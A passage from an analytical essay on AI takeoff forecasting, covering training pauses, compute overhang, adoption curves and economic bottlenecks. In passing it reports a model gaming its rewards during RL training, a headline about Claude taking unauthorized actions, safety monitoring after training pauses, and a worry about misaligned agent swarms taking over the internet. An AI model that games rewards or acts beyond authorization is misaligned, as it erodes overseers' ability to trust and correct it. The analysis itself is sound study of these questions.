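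If the company instead trains nothing new for six months, its best model stays the same while unused hardware accumulates. The measured delay is six months on the last day of the pause, then falls to 2.4 months once a new model makes full use of the extra hardware.

OpenAI's two dated pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they had stopped all of its software progress, the same shares would give a delay of ten days. Much of the research continued, so ten days is too high for these two pauses, but the figure leaves out the longer hold on the largest run and the work postponed until safer computing environments were ready. The September pause may also have delayed progress more per day, because researchers lost access to the frontier models they use to build the next ones.

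Postponing a training run is different again, because progress can continue in the meantime. If Anthropic's researchers keep improving algorithms and its computing capacity keeps growing until January, the postponed run starts six weeks late but benefits from six weeks' more progress. The resulting model may be exactly as good as the old trend predicts for its new date. Lasting delay comes from research that did not happen during the postponement. Anthropic says it used the time to move staff to security, so some research was probably lost, but the lasting delay is shorter than six weeks unless nearly all research stopped.

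A small, literal case of C(t − L), in which today's AI returns to an earlier state, also occurred in 2026. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on its model Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, then resumed training from an earlier copy.

### Whether unused hardware makes up the lost time

Opponents of pauses often argue that hardware accumulated during a pause makes later progress faster. They call this hardware a compute overhang, meaning computing capacity that developers have not yet used to train more capable AI. When the pause ends, developers can jump to a much larger training run, and people see fewer of the intermediate systems they could have learned from.

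In the example, the six-month halt leaves 3.6 months' worth of hardware growth in reserve. If developers use it up over the following year, they make 15.6 months of progress in that year, 1.3 times the normal rate. The pause gives people more time before takeoff, but a takeoff that starts just after the pause and ends after the catch-up is up to 3.6 months shorter than it would have been.

Software can catch up too, because a company returning from a pause has more chips for experiments and can still find improvements comparatively easily. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, if each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last and algorithms normally improve 3.5-fold a year, a company that stops for six months recovers half of the lost software progress in about five months. This cuts the delay from 2.4 months to 1.2. The company catches up because the research it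 missed would have used a smaller stock of chips, and so is much smaller than the research it does later.

The effect could be greater if the pause comes just before AI takes over AI research. Suppose the stock of chips doubles during the pause and research speed is proportional to the square root of computation. A takeoff driven by software alone would then last 8.5 months instead of 12.

One good reply to this argument is that AI can at most catch up to where it would have been without the pause, unless the pause itself makes companies build more hardware. Another is that a chip left idle for two weeks cannot do four weeks' work in the next two, so only growth in the number and quality of chips carries over.

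A long pause would probably also reduce that growth. Companies buy chips because they expect to earn money from better models, and would buy fewer if they could not train them. Whoever imposes the pause can also limit how fast training runs grow afterwards, or stop hardware from growing. In the 60/40 example, a permanent freeze on hardware leaves progress at 0.4 of its old speed, so a milestone five years away would be 12.5 years away instead. The real delay would be longer, since algorithms also improve more slowly when computation for experiments stops growing.

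The size of the overhang therefore depends on how long the pause lasts and what it covers. OpenAI's 25-day pause would have left about 15 days' worth of hardware growth unused, too little to change the length of a takeoff noticeably. A two-year ban on large training runs could leave more than a year's worth if it didn't limit chip purchases and companies kept buying.

### Why a few weeks hardly show in capability indices

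A two-week pause would be hard to find in an index such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, two weeks of progress adds about 0.6 of a point. If individual models scatter by two points around the trend, that scatter is equivalent to about seven weeks of progress.

The record of best scores also moves only when someone releases a better model. If one company pauses while a competitor continues, the competitor's next release can set the record on schedule. The effect of a pause comes late, too. Astra appeared within a week of the restart on August 28, but the restarted run was for future versions of Astra, so any delay would show in those.

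Evidence from inside a company is no more precise. The year over which METR measured Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration includes the summer pauses. If Anthropic lost four full weeks of progress, it progressed about 2.1 times as fast as before in the other 48. The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 is well within METR's margin of error.

The pauses could also have distorted the pace multiplier for *AI 2027* only slightly. Even if all progress had stopped for 25 days, that would be 4% of the 19 months between the scenario's publication and November 2026, and correcting for it would raise a multiplier of 0.75 to 0.78.

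### Costs that remain after the restart

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the inference (running a trained model) that it monitors. This extra computation continues after training resumes, so it may look like a lower rate of progress, but whether it actually lowers the rate depends on what else is growing.

The monitoring reduces useful computation by at most a factor of 1.2, or 0.26 of a doubling. Before takeoff, if effective compute doubles every six months, this causes a fixed delay of about seven weeks, plus somewhat more for the experiments that the company can no longer run. During a software-driven takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, the monitoring instead lowers the rate of progress, because no hardware growth makes up for the lost computation. If research speed rises with the square root of computation, the takeoff runs at 0.91 of its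 former speed, so 12 months of progress take about 13.

Recurring pauses can also add up to a lower growth rate. Both companies restarted when safeguards were ready, not on a preset date. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments. If every new generation of models needs such a pause, the total delay grows with the number of generations, and it grows faster if better models need longer pauses.

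### Amodei's "extra year or two"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much larger slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that slowing down would greatly reduce the risk if developers gained "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability and used it for safety research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needs pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

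An extra year sounds like a fixed delay, but Amodei describes a lower rate. In the essay, he asks companies to slow the pace of improvement and says that this does not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

How much slower progress would have to be depends on how far away the critical level is. By the rate-scaling formula, delaying a milestone that is T away by L requires a relative speed of T/(T + L):

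| Time to the milestone at full speed | Relative speed for one extra year | Relative speed for two extra years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 years | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 years | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. If that is the critical level, gaining an extra year before reaching it means slowing progress to between a third and a half of its original speed, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark that progress will still seem fast. If the critical level is four years away, slowing progress by a fifth is enough. The effect also depends on whether the limit stays in force after that level is reached. At half speed throughout, a one-year takeoff lasts two years, but if companies return to full speed at the critical level, the proposal amounts to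 a one-year delay for everything that follows.

Anthropic's first concrete step is much smaller. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), that 14-day waits gain very little time. If six more generations separate today's AI from systems that people can no longer stop, six such waits add up to 84 days. Häggström assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that no overhang builds up. On the same assumptions, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the time Amodei asked for.

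The assumption of no progress is generous to Anthropic, as Häggström intends, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If each generation makes research k times as fast as the one before, a wait of w days delays research by at most w(1 − 1/k) days. With k = 2, a 14-day wait delays research by at most seven days per generation, or 42 days over six generations. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by at most six to nine months over the same six generations.

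A waiting period also acts inside the feedback loop, and it recurs with each generation. If generations would otherwise come every six months and research stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would reduce the speed to 0.93 of what it would be without the wait, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to 0.67. Like a training run of fixed length, the wait slows the late part of a takeoff most.

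## Adoption lags and adoption ceilings in past technologies and in AI

Training runs, pauses and waiting periods affect when AI reaches a given level, but they don't limit how much people eventually use it. Economic historians have studied both when countries adopted older technologies and how much they used them, and have found that a country can adopt a technology early and still use little of it.

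### Telling a late start from low use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. The data cover 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. Most of the data measure quantities, such as the tonnage of ships or the number of cars, rather than the share of people or firms that use a technology.

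A country may have few cars because cars arrived late or because its people buy fewer of them at every stage of adoption, and the number of cars alone isn't enough to tell which. If that number is plotted over time on a logarithmic scale, a late arrival shifts the country's curve to the right by a fixed delay, while lower use shifts it down, which is equivalent to multiplying the number of cars by a fixed fraction.

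Comin and Hobijn distinguish adoption lags from adoption ceilings by the curvature of the adoption curve. In their model, a technology improves through a stream of new versions, and later versions add proportionally less than early ones, so use grows quickly at first and then more slowly. If T is the year of adoption and t is the current year, the logarithm of use contains a term proportional to ln(t − T), which adds to growth in proportion to 1/(t − T). This contribution is five times as large ten years after adoption as it is fifty years after. After adjusting for income and a trend common to all countries, a curve that is still steep therefore implies a recent start, whatever its level.

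Suppose a country's use of a technology is proportional to the number of years since adoption. One country adopts the technology in 1900 and another in 1930. A third also adopts it in 1900 but always uses a quarter as much as the first. In 1940, the second and third countries both use a quarter as much as the first. By 2000, the second uses 70% as much as the first, while the third still uses a quarter as much.

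In the 2008 draft of their paper, Comin and Hobijn date the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Japan had more shipping than Argentina, but its curve was steeper, so the model gives it a later date.

The method fails when the data don't show the bend in the curve. Almost a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs gave an implausible adoption date, more than ten years before the technology was invented. In some, the data were too noisy to show the bend. In others, the data began long after adoption, when the curve was already nearly straight. Comin and Hobijn kept 836 pairs.

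### Shorter lags and wider gaps

The lag between invention and adoption averaged 45 years in the published paper and 47 in the draft, which also gives a median of 35 years and a standard deviation of 39. Ships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented. Computers did not start this trend, which was about as strong before 1950 as after.

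Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They also estimated the vertical shift, which they call the intensity of use (the "long-run penetration rate" in an earlier version, Comin and Mestieri (2013)). The average adoption lag was 42 years, and the average intensity outside the West was 47% of the Western level. Intensity is a productivity measure, and with their parameter values, raising it by 1% raises a technology's output by about 4.6%, so the gap in output is much wider than a factor of two.

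Over two centuries, the lags of Western and other countries converged while their intensities diverged. The fitted trends of Comin and Mestieri imply these values:

| Year of invention | Western lag (years) | Lag elsewhere (years) | Intensity elsewhere, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 | 79 | 55% |
| 1980 | 11 | 14 | 25% |

The trend in intensity is noisy, since the year of invention explains only 11% of the variation outside the West. But Comin and Mestieri still found the divergence in every alternative specification they tried, including one that let the bend differ between countries.

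They also fed both trends into a growth model, in which differences in diffusion alone widened the income gap between Western and other countries by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000. The actual factor was 3.9. Lags explain a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century. Intensity explains the divergence in the twentieth, when new technologies reached poor countries fairly soon but those countries used much less of them.

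### How far the history applies to AI

A forecaster should therefore set the delay and the level of AI adoption separately. The history supports a short delay for AI, but not the assumption that full use will follow. The level in these studies is a fixed share, so it is a true ceiling only for quantities with a maximum, such as the share of firms that adopt.

The trend towards shorter lags can't continue at the same rate. Comin and Mestieri put the internet's average lag at six years. If lags had kept shrinking from there by 4.3 years per decade, they would have reached zero for technologies invented in about 1997.

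The comparison with AI has two other weaknesses. The historical lag runs from a technology's invention to its adoption by a country, so it is weak evidence of how long firms within that country take to adopt it. An online AI service can reach most countries at once, so the national lag could be close to zero while most firms still take years. Both studies also cover only major technologies that spread widely enough to leave records in many countries, so they leave out technologies that failed to spread.

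The lag is also constant for each country and technology, so these models cannot represent delays that shrink as AI improves. New versions of a technology also appear at the same pace in these models however many countries adopt it. That is reasonable for AI used in shops or hospitals, but not for AI used in AI research, where adoption can affect how quickly better AI is developed.

### Access, use and effect

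Published figures for AI adoption range from under a fifth to more than three quarters, mostly because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. Firms answer the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, individuals answer the Real-Time Population Survey, and executives answer the Atlanta Federal Reserve's Survey of Business Uncertainty.

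| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers whose employer has adopted AI, according to executives | 78% |
| Workers whose employer uses large language models, according to executives | 54% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers who used it at work every day of the last week | 12% |
| Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 18% |

Allen treats the 78% as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work. It exceeds the 18% partly because large firms adopt AI most and employ the most people. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but 56% of employment. According to the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), weighting the bureau's survey by employment raises the share from 18% to 32%, which closes only about a quarter of the gap. Allen suggests that executives may also count more trivial uses, or feel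 pressure to report that their firm uses AI.

Generative AI use has spread among workers without becoming more frequent. The share of workers who use it daily grew by 32% in a year, about as fast as the share who use it at all, so daily users were still 29% of all users at the end of the year.

The Census survey has the longest series on AI use by firms, but its question changed in November 2025. Before then, it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any of its business functions". Under the old question, the share rose by 3.9 percentage points in a year, to just under 10% in September 2025. The first survey with the new question gave 17.3%, so joining the two series would overstate growth. A single factor can't correct for the change, because Allen finds that it raised the reported share by 47% in professional services and by 159%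 in manufacturing.

The newest figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The national share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The Census Bureau then changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The change seems to have made little difference, since the next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%.

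Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI over the six surveys to early October, up from about 30% in February. The figure for firms with five to nine employees was 21.1%.

There is much less evidence on AI's effects than on its adoption. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners who had attended the bank's training programme, a sample that doesn't represent small businesses in general. Of these owners, 86% used AI. Among the users, 93% reported some positive impact, but only 18% had fully integrated AI into their core operations, and 84% said it had not changed their workforce. Larger effects appear mainly in expectations. *Firm Data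 on AI* (Allen, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) finds that senior executives expect larger productivity gains from AI, and lower employment, than workers do.

The choice among these figures affects a forecast of impact takeoff more than a year or two of delay would. A forecaster who takes 78% or 86% as the current level of adoption will conclude that adoption is nearly complete, although most of those users have changed little about how they work.

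### Why early data fit almost any ceiling

Modellers often represent adoption by a logistic curve, which has an S shape:

y(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

K is the adoption curve's ceiling, r sets its speed, and m is its midpoint, the date when adoption reaches half of K. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) uses this curve to stress-test whether rapid AI adoption could cause an economic crisis by cutting wages and therefore demand. Chen sets K at 80% of the tasks that AI technically can do, so if AI eventually becomes able to do 60% of all tasks, firms end up automating about 48% of all tasks. Chen regards the speed as critical because slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt.

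Lowering r alone tilts the curve around its midpoint, which is different from rate scaling. With K at 80%, m at 2030 and r at 1 per year, adoption in 2026 is 1.4%, but halving r raises it to 9.5%. To run the whole process at half speed from 2026, the forecaster also has to move m to 2034.

Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the curve is almost exponential:

y(t) ≈ K·e^(r(t − m)).

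Early adoption grows approximately exponentially at rate r, so halving the ceiling has the same effect on early data as delaying the midpoint by one doubling time, ln 2/r. At r = 0.5 per year, that delay is 1.4 years.

Suppose one forecaster lowers the adoption ceiling from 80% to 40%, while another keeps it at 80% and moves the midpoint 1.4 years later. Eight years before the original midpoint, adoption is 0.7% in both forecasts. Four years before it, adoption is 4.8% with the lower ceiling and 5.1% with the later midpoint. Four years after it, the figures are 35% and 63%.

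In practice the speed is also unknown, which makes the problem worse. The three logistic curves in the table all pass through the Census figures of 17.3% in November 2025 and 24.6% in October 2026. They illustrate the problem and are not forecasts.

| Ceiling | Speed r (per year) | Midpoint | April 2026 | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | December 2028 | 20.7% | 35% | 47% | 71% |
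| 50% | 0.69 | October 2026 | 20.9% | 33% | 40% | 47% |
| 30% | 1.37 | August 2025 | 21.4% | 28% | 30% | 30% |

The curves with ceilings of 100% and 50% never differ by more than 0.2 percentage points between the two dates where they meet. Successive surveys vary far more than that. In early 2026, for example, the share fell by 1.4 points in two weeks. A year later the curves are still only two points apart, but by 2030 the gap is 24 points.

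A dip in the data can also look like a ceiling. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census figures in which AI use among the largest firms had fallen from about 14% to 12% over the summer, so adoption seemed to have peaked very early. In Willison's update, AI use in the same group rose by about ten percentage points between February and October 2026. The survey question had changed in between, so nobody knows what the old series would have shown, but a ceiling near 14% on any broad measure of use can now be ruled out.

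### Observations that would separate the forms

For a logistic curve, the growth rate relative to the current level is

y′/y = r(1 − y/K).

If a forecaster plots this growth rate against the level of adoption, the points fall on a straight line that starts at r and reaches zero at K. A lower ceiling moves the point where the line reaches zero, while a lower speed slows growth at every level without moving that point. A fixed delay doesn't change the line, because adoption passes through the same levels at the same growth rates, only later. To detect a delay, the forecaster therefore has to compare the dates of adoption with other dates, such as those in a forecast or from another country.

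Adoption rises fastest when it reaches half its ceiling. Once the yearly gains have clearly begun to shrink, the ceiling is roughly twice the adoption level at which they peaked. This assumes that the curve is symmetric and that the ceiling doesn't change.

So far, AI adoption in the Census surveys has been speeding up. Averaged over four surveys at a time, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.5% in early December 2025 to 19.9% in late April 2026, then to 23.9% in mid-September. That is a gain of 2.4 points in the first interval and 3.9 in the second, which was equally long. Relative growth rose from 14% to 20%, whereas on a logistic curve with a constant ceiling K and speed r it can only fall. Some of the increase may be noise. Better AI may also have raised the ceiling or the speed during the year, in which case a curve fitted to the first few months would have underestimated the ceiling.

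When the ceiling moves, forecasters need to measure capability as well as use. In Chen's model, the share of tasks that firms automate is the share AI can do multiplied by the share of those that firms have adopted. If 20% of tasks are automated, AI might be capable of 25% with adoption already at its ceiling of 80%, or capable of 60% with adoption at a third. In the first case use would stop growing unless AI improved, but in the second it could reach 48% of tasks without further progress in AI, if adoption rose to the same 80% ceiling. If use levels off while capability keeps growing, the limit is either adoption or some scarce input that production also needs.

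Industries that adopted AI early may reach a ceiling first. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI in early May 2026, twice the national rate, with no statistically significant change since December. About 42% expected to use it within six months. If this sector stays near 40% while others catch up, a ceiling far below 100% becomes much more likely. Five months without a significant change is weak evidence of a ceiling, because surveys of a single sector could easily miss a rise of a few points.

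Firms' expectations may give about six months' warning that AI adoption is nearing a ceiling. TechInformed describes a working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares expected use in the Census survey with actual use six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. In 2023, firms expected use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. If the expected share falls to the current share and stays there, adoption is probably close to a limit, at least for the AI then on sale.

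The Census Bureau also asks firms that don't use AI why they don't. If a firm says it has no use for AI in its business, that is evidence of a ceiling, while if it says it is still training staff, that is evidence of a delay. These answers can help distinguish the two before adoption starts to level off, although a firm that sees no use for today's AI may find one for a better system.

The share of firms using AI may level off while the amount of work they give it keeps growing. The Census survey doesn't capture this growth, because it counts a firm that used AI once in two weeks the same as one that relies on it for its daily operations. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* found that the diffusion of older technologies no longer follows a logistic curve once the data include how much each adopter uses the technology. Forecasters of AI's economic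 impact therefore also need a measure of volume, such as hours of use or the share of tasks done by AI.

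## Limits on output from scarce inputs

When AI multiplies some inputs to production and others stay scarce, the scarce ones limit output. A building firm could fully adopt AI for design, planning and paperwork and still build few extra houses, because it would also need more land, bricks and cranes.

### How scarcity creates a ceiling

Economists often describe such limits with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

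Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, L is cognitive labour (by people and AI), K is physical capital, and a is the weight of capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is below zero, σ is below one, and neither input can fully make up for a shortage of the other. L^ρ then shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and output approaches

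Y = a^(1/ρ)·K.

With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, the limit on output is 4K. If K and L both start at 1, output starts at 1, and adding labour alone can raise it at most fourfold. Most of the gain comes early, since ten times as much labour raises output to 2.3, a hundred times to 3.3 and a thousand times to 3.8.

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed, according to *Takeoff speeds report*.

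Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express the ceiling in terms of what the economy pays for each input. If a share s of GDP now pays for the inputs that become unlimited, output can rise at most by the factor (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). This gives the following factors:

| Share of GDP paid for the unlimited inputs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
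| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 400 |

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so even unlimited free software would add only a few percent to GDP. The second row is Jones and Tonetti's example for cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of all labour income. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by 19%. The last row shows how much the result depends on the elasticity when only a small part of the economy stays scarce.

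### When the ceiling moves

Output cannot exceed 4K, and this limit rises as K, the scarce input, grows. Once cognitive labour is abundant, output grows only as fast as K, so the limit on output also limits its growth rate.

Suppose that cognitive labour grows tenfold every year while capital grows by 3%, with the same a and ρ as before:

| Year | Growth of output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 136% |
| 2 | 48% |
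| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 5 | 4.5% |
| 6 | 3.5% |

The first doubling of output takes nine months, the second takes two years, and the third takes more than twenty. Cognitive labour grows as fast in the sixth year as in the first, but its share of income falls from 50% to 9% when there is a hundred times as much of it as capital. Further growth in cognitive labour then adds little to output.

By Davidson's economic measure, the time growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%, this takeoff is very brief. By the fifth year, growth is back below 5%, although AI is still improving at full speed. With a lower ceiling, the economic takeoff may never begin. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of a journal article by Jones, gains like the 19% from cognitive work are likely to take a few decades. Spread over twenty years, a 19%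 gain adds less than one percentage point a year, so growth that starts at 2% never reaches 5%. A capability takeoff could start and finish in that time.

A scarce input limits growth less if investment can expand its supply. Physical capital is scarce only for a while, because the extra output can pay for more of it. In an economy that invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and has capital worth 2.5 years of output, capital grows by 3% a year. If unlimited cognitive labour quadruples output, capital grows by 27% a year, before allowing for construction delays. Investment can't increase the supply of land, and it increases the supply of experienced safety inspectors only slowly.

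### Weak links in Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti combine a ceiling of this kind with a feedback loop. In their model, production requires a fixed set of tasks, and each is a weak link because no amount of the others can replace it. Within each task, however, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms switch to machines once those are cheaper. Part of output funds research, which improves machines faster than people and so makes it worthwhile to automate more tasks. Automation in turn speeds up research, because research uses the same tasks as other production.

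The elasticity of 0.3 comes from a survey of estimates for capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of income paid to computers in American business, which has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research list essential tasks and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in American business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. From this and official productivity data, they infer that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at their tasks. They call the measurement "heroic". If the true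 rate of automation were half as high, the 3.6 points would fall to 0.1.

In a simulation that extends this history into the future, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. In a second simulation, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Even in this extreme case, growth takes well over a decade to rise from 5% to 20%.

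Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a measure of increasing returns, which is roughly

Φ = (h + x/(1 − σ))/g.

Here h is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, x is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth rate of output. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. With h at 0.5%, x at 1.7% and g at 3%, Φ is just below one, and growth rises very slowly towards a high but finite rate. With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4%, Φ is about two. If the elasticity were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, Φ would be 1.3 at the historical automation rate of 1.7%, so even that rate would lead to an explosion.

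Long-run growth depends on whether machines can take over the last few tasks. Growth explodes if they can take over every task, but if people must always do 3% of tasks, it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Under the historical calibration, the paths with and without a permanent limit are indistinguishable for 75 years. As with early adoption data, we can't tell from past growth where the ceiling is.

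Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May (Jones 2026), shows growth in the faster scenario reaching 13% instead of just under 10%. Jones also warns that weak links delay AI's benefits but not its harms, because raising output requires improving nearly every link, while an attacker needs to break only one, for instance by hacking the financial system. This supports Kokotajlo's case against measuring takeoff by economic growth.

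### The case for explosive growth

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu avoid human weak links by assuming AI that can replace human workers across most or all of the economy. They also argue that automating many tasks within a short period could cause a surge in output, though perhaps a temporary one, even without the increasing returns and fast-growing AI workforce in their growth models. The growth rates in the table above, which fall from 136% to 3.5%, show such a surge.

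Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth, including scarce land, energy and capital. They complain that many critics name a bottleneck without calculating how much growth it would still allow. They still take the objections seriously, and estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

Jones and Tonetti provide the kind of calculation that Erdil and Besiroglu found missing, but the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both predict explosive growth if machines can do everything. Erdil and Besiroglu ask what happens after AI can replace workers, while most of the slowness in Jones and Tonetti's simulations comes from the decades before that point. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues also allows a growth singularity despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated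 fast enough.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Bayesian Investor accepts their model but expects robots to match typical human workers at general physical labour around 2030. Inputs like energy, rather than the slow improvement of human labour, would then limit growth. The prediction assumes that the rapid progress in METR's time horizons will extend to physical work, but the post offers little evidence for this beyond a few results in robot dexterity. The post does identify a real weakness in the model's historical calibration, which uses data that end between 2017 and 2023 and so contain almost nothing about general-purpose AI.

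### Human and regulatory bottlenecks

Permission is a different kind of scarce input because more capable robots don't produce more of it. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) gives the example of medicines. Even if AI produces good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, the number of new drugs still depends on how fast the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them.

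Suppose a regulator can review 50 drugs a year and receives 40 applications. If applications rise tenfold to 400, reviews rise only to 50, and after that they grow no faster than the regulator's capacity. If the regulator instead had unlimited capacity but required eight years of trials for each drug, the full tenfold increase would arrive eight years late. Limited staff therefore create a ceiling, while a required trial period creates a fixed delay. Real approval systems have both. The ceiling also limits the number of drugs more than their total value, since the regulator could choose the best 50 of the 400.

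Cowen expects similar limits from energy supplies, slow adopters and employees who dislike AI. When people and AI work together, the weakest performer may determine the result. That will increasingly be the human, which means much of the extra intelligence is wasted. Cowen also expects slow-moving sectors, many of them run or subsidised by governments, to make up a growing share of the economy as AI makes other things cheaper. In the CES function, the scarce input's share of income likewise rises as the other input becomes abundant.

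Cowen guesses that AI will raise growth by half a percentage point a year. By 2060, this would make the economy about 19% larger than it would otherwise be, somewhat more than the 13% in Jones and Tonetti's historical simulation. Cowen's figure doesn't come from a model, so its rough agreement with the simulation adds little support to either.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could prevent explosive growth for long. Blocking AI everywhere would generally take lasting global coordination, which is hard to sustain when the rewards for defecting are large and the cost of training AI keeps falling. This is a good argument about bans on AI itself, but it works less well for drug approval, because a country can keep its own approvals slow without anyone else's cooperation. Still, if other countries approved drugs faster and visibly benefited, a slow regulator would come under pressure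 to change.

### Computation for experiments

The same production function appears in the debate over a software intelligence explosion. Here K is the computation available for experiments, L is the cognitive labour of AI researchers, and Y is the pace of software progress. A ceiling on Y limits speed from the outset, as fixed-length training runs do. Software can keep improving after the pace reaches this ceiling, but it will do so more slowly as new ideas become harder to find.

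Epoch AI argued that this limit could end an explosion early. It cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and said that complementarity of that strength would stop the acceleration before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson's reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calculates that at this elasticity, with equal weights on the two inputs, even infinitely many brilliant AI researchers could speed up software progress to only about six times today's rate. A sixfold limit would rule out the explosions simulated by Davidson and Houlden that fit ten years of AI progress into one year.

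Davidson considers a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because abundant AI researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early. Estimates from manufacturing also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones, and they cover small changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an explosion would multiply that ratio many thousands of times.

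Better algorithms also let developers run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't let developers run more of those. Davidson responds that the number of such experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen over the past decade, and that this hasn't slowed algorithmic progress.

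Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which puts the maximum speed-up above 30-fold, and that the limit would matter little in the early stages. The formula implies that the limit matters sooner than this suggests, because with a thousand times as much cognitive labour, progress is 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2, compared with 32 times if ρ is 0. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training computation grows 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

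Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computation and labour from 27 company-years of data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computation at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computation became cheaper relative to staff, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave an estimated elasticity of 2.58. At that value, computation and labour are substitutes and there is no maximum speed.

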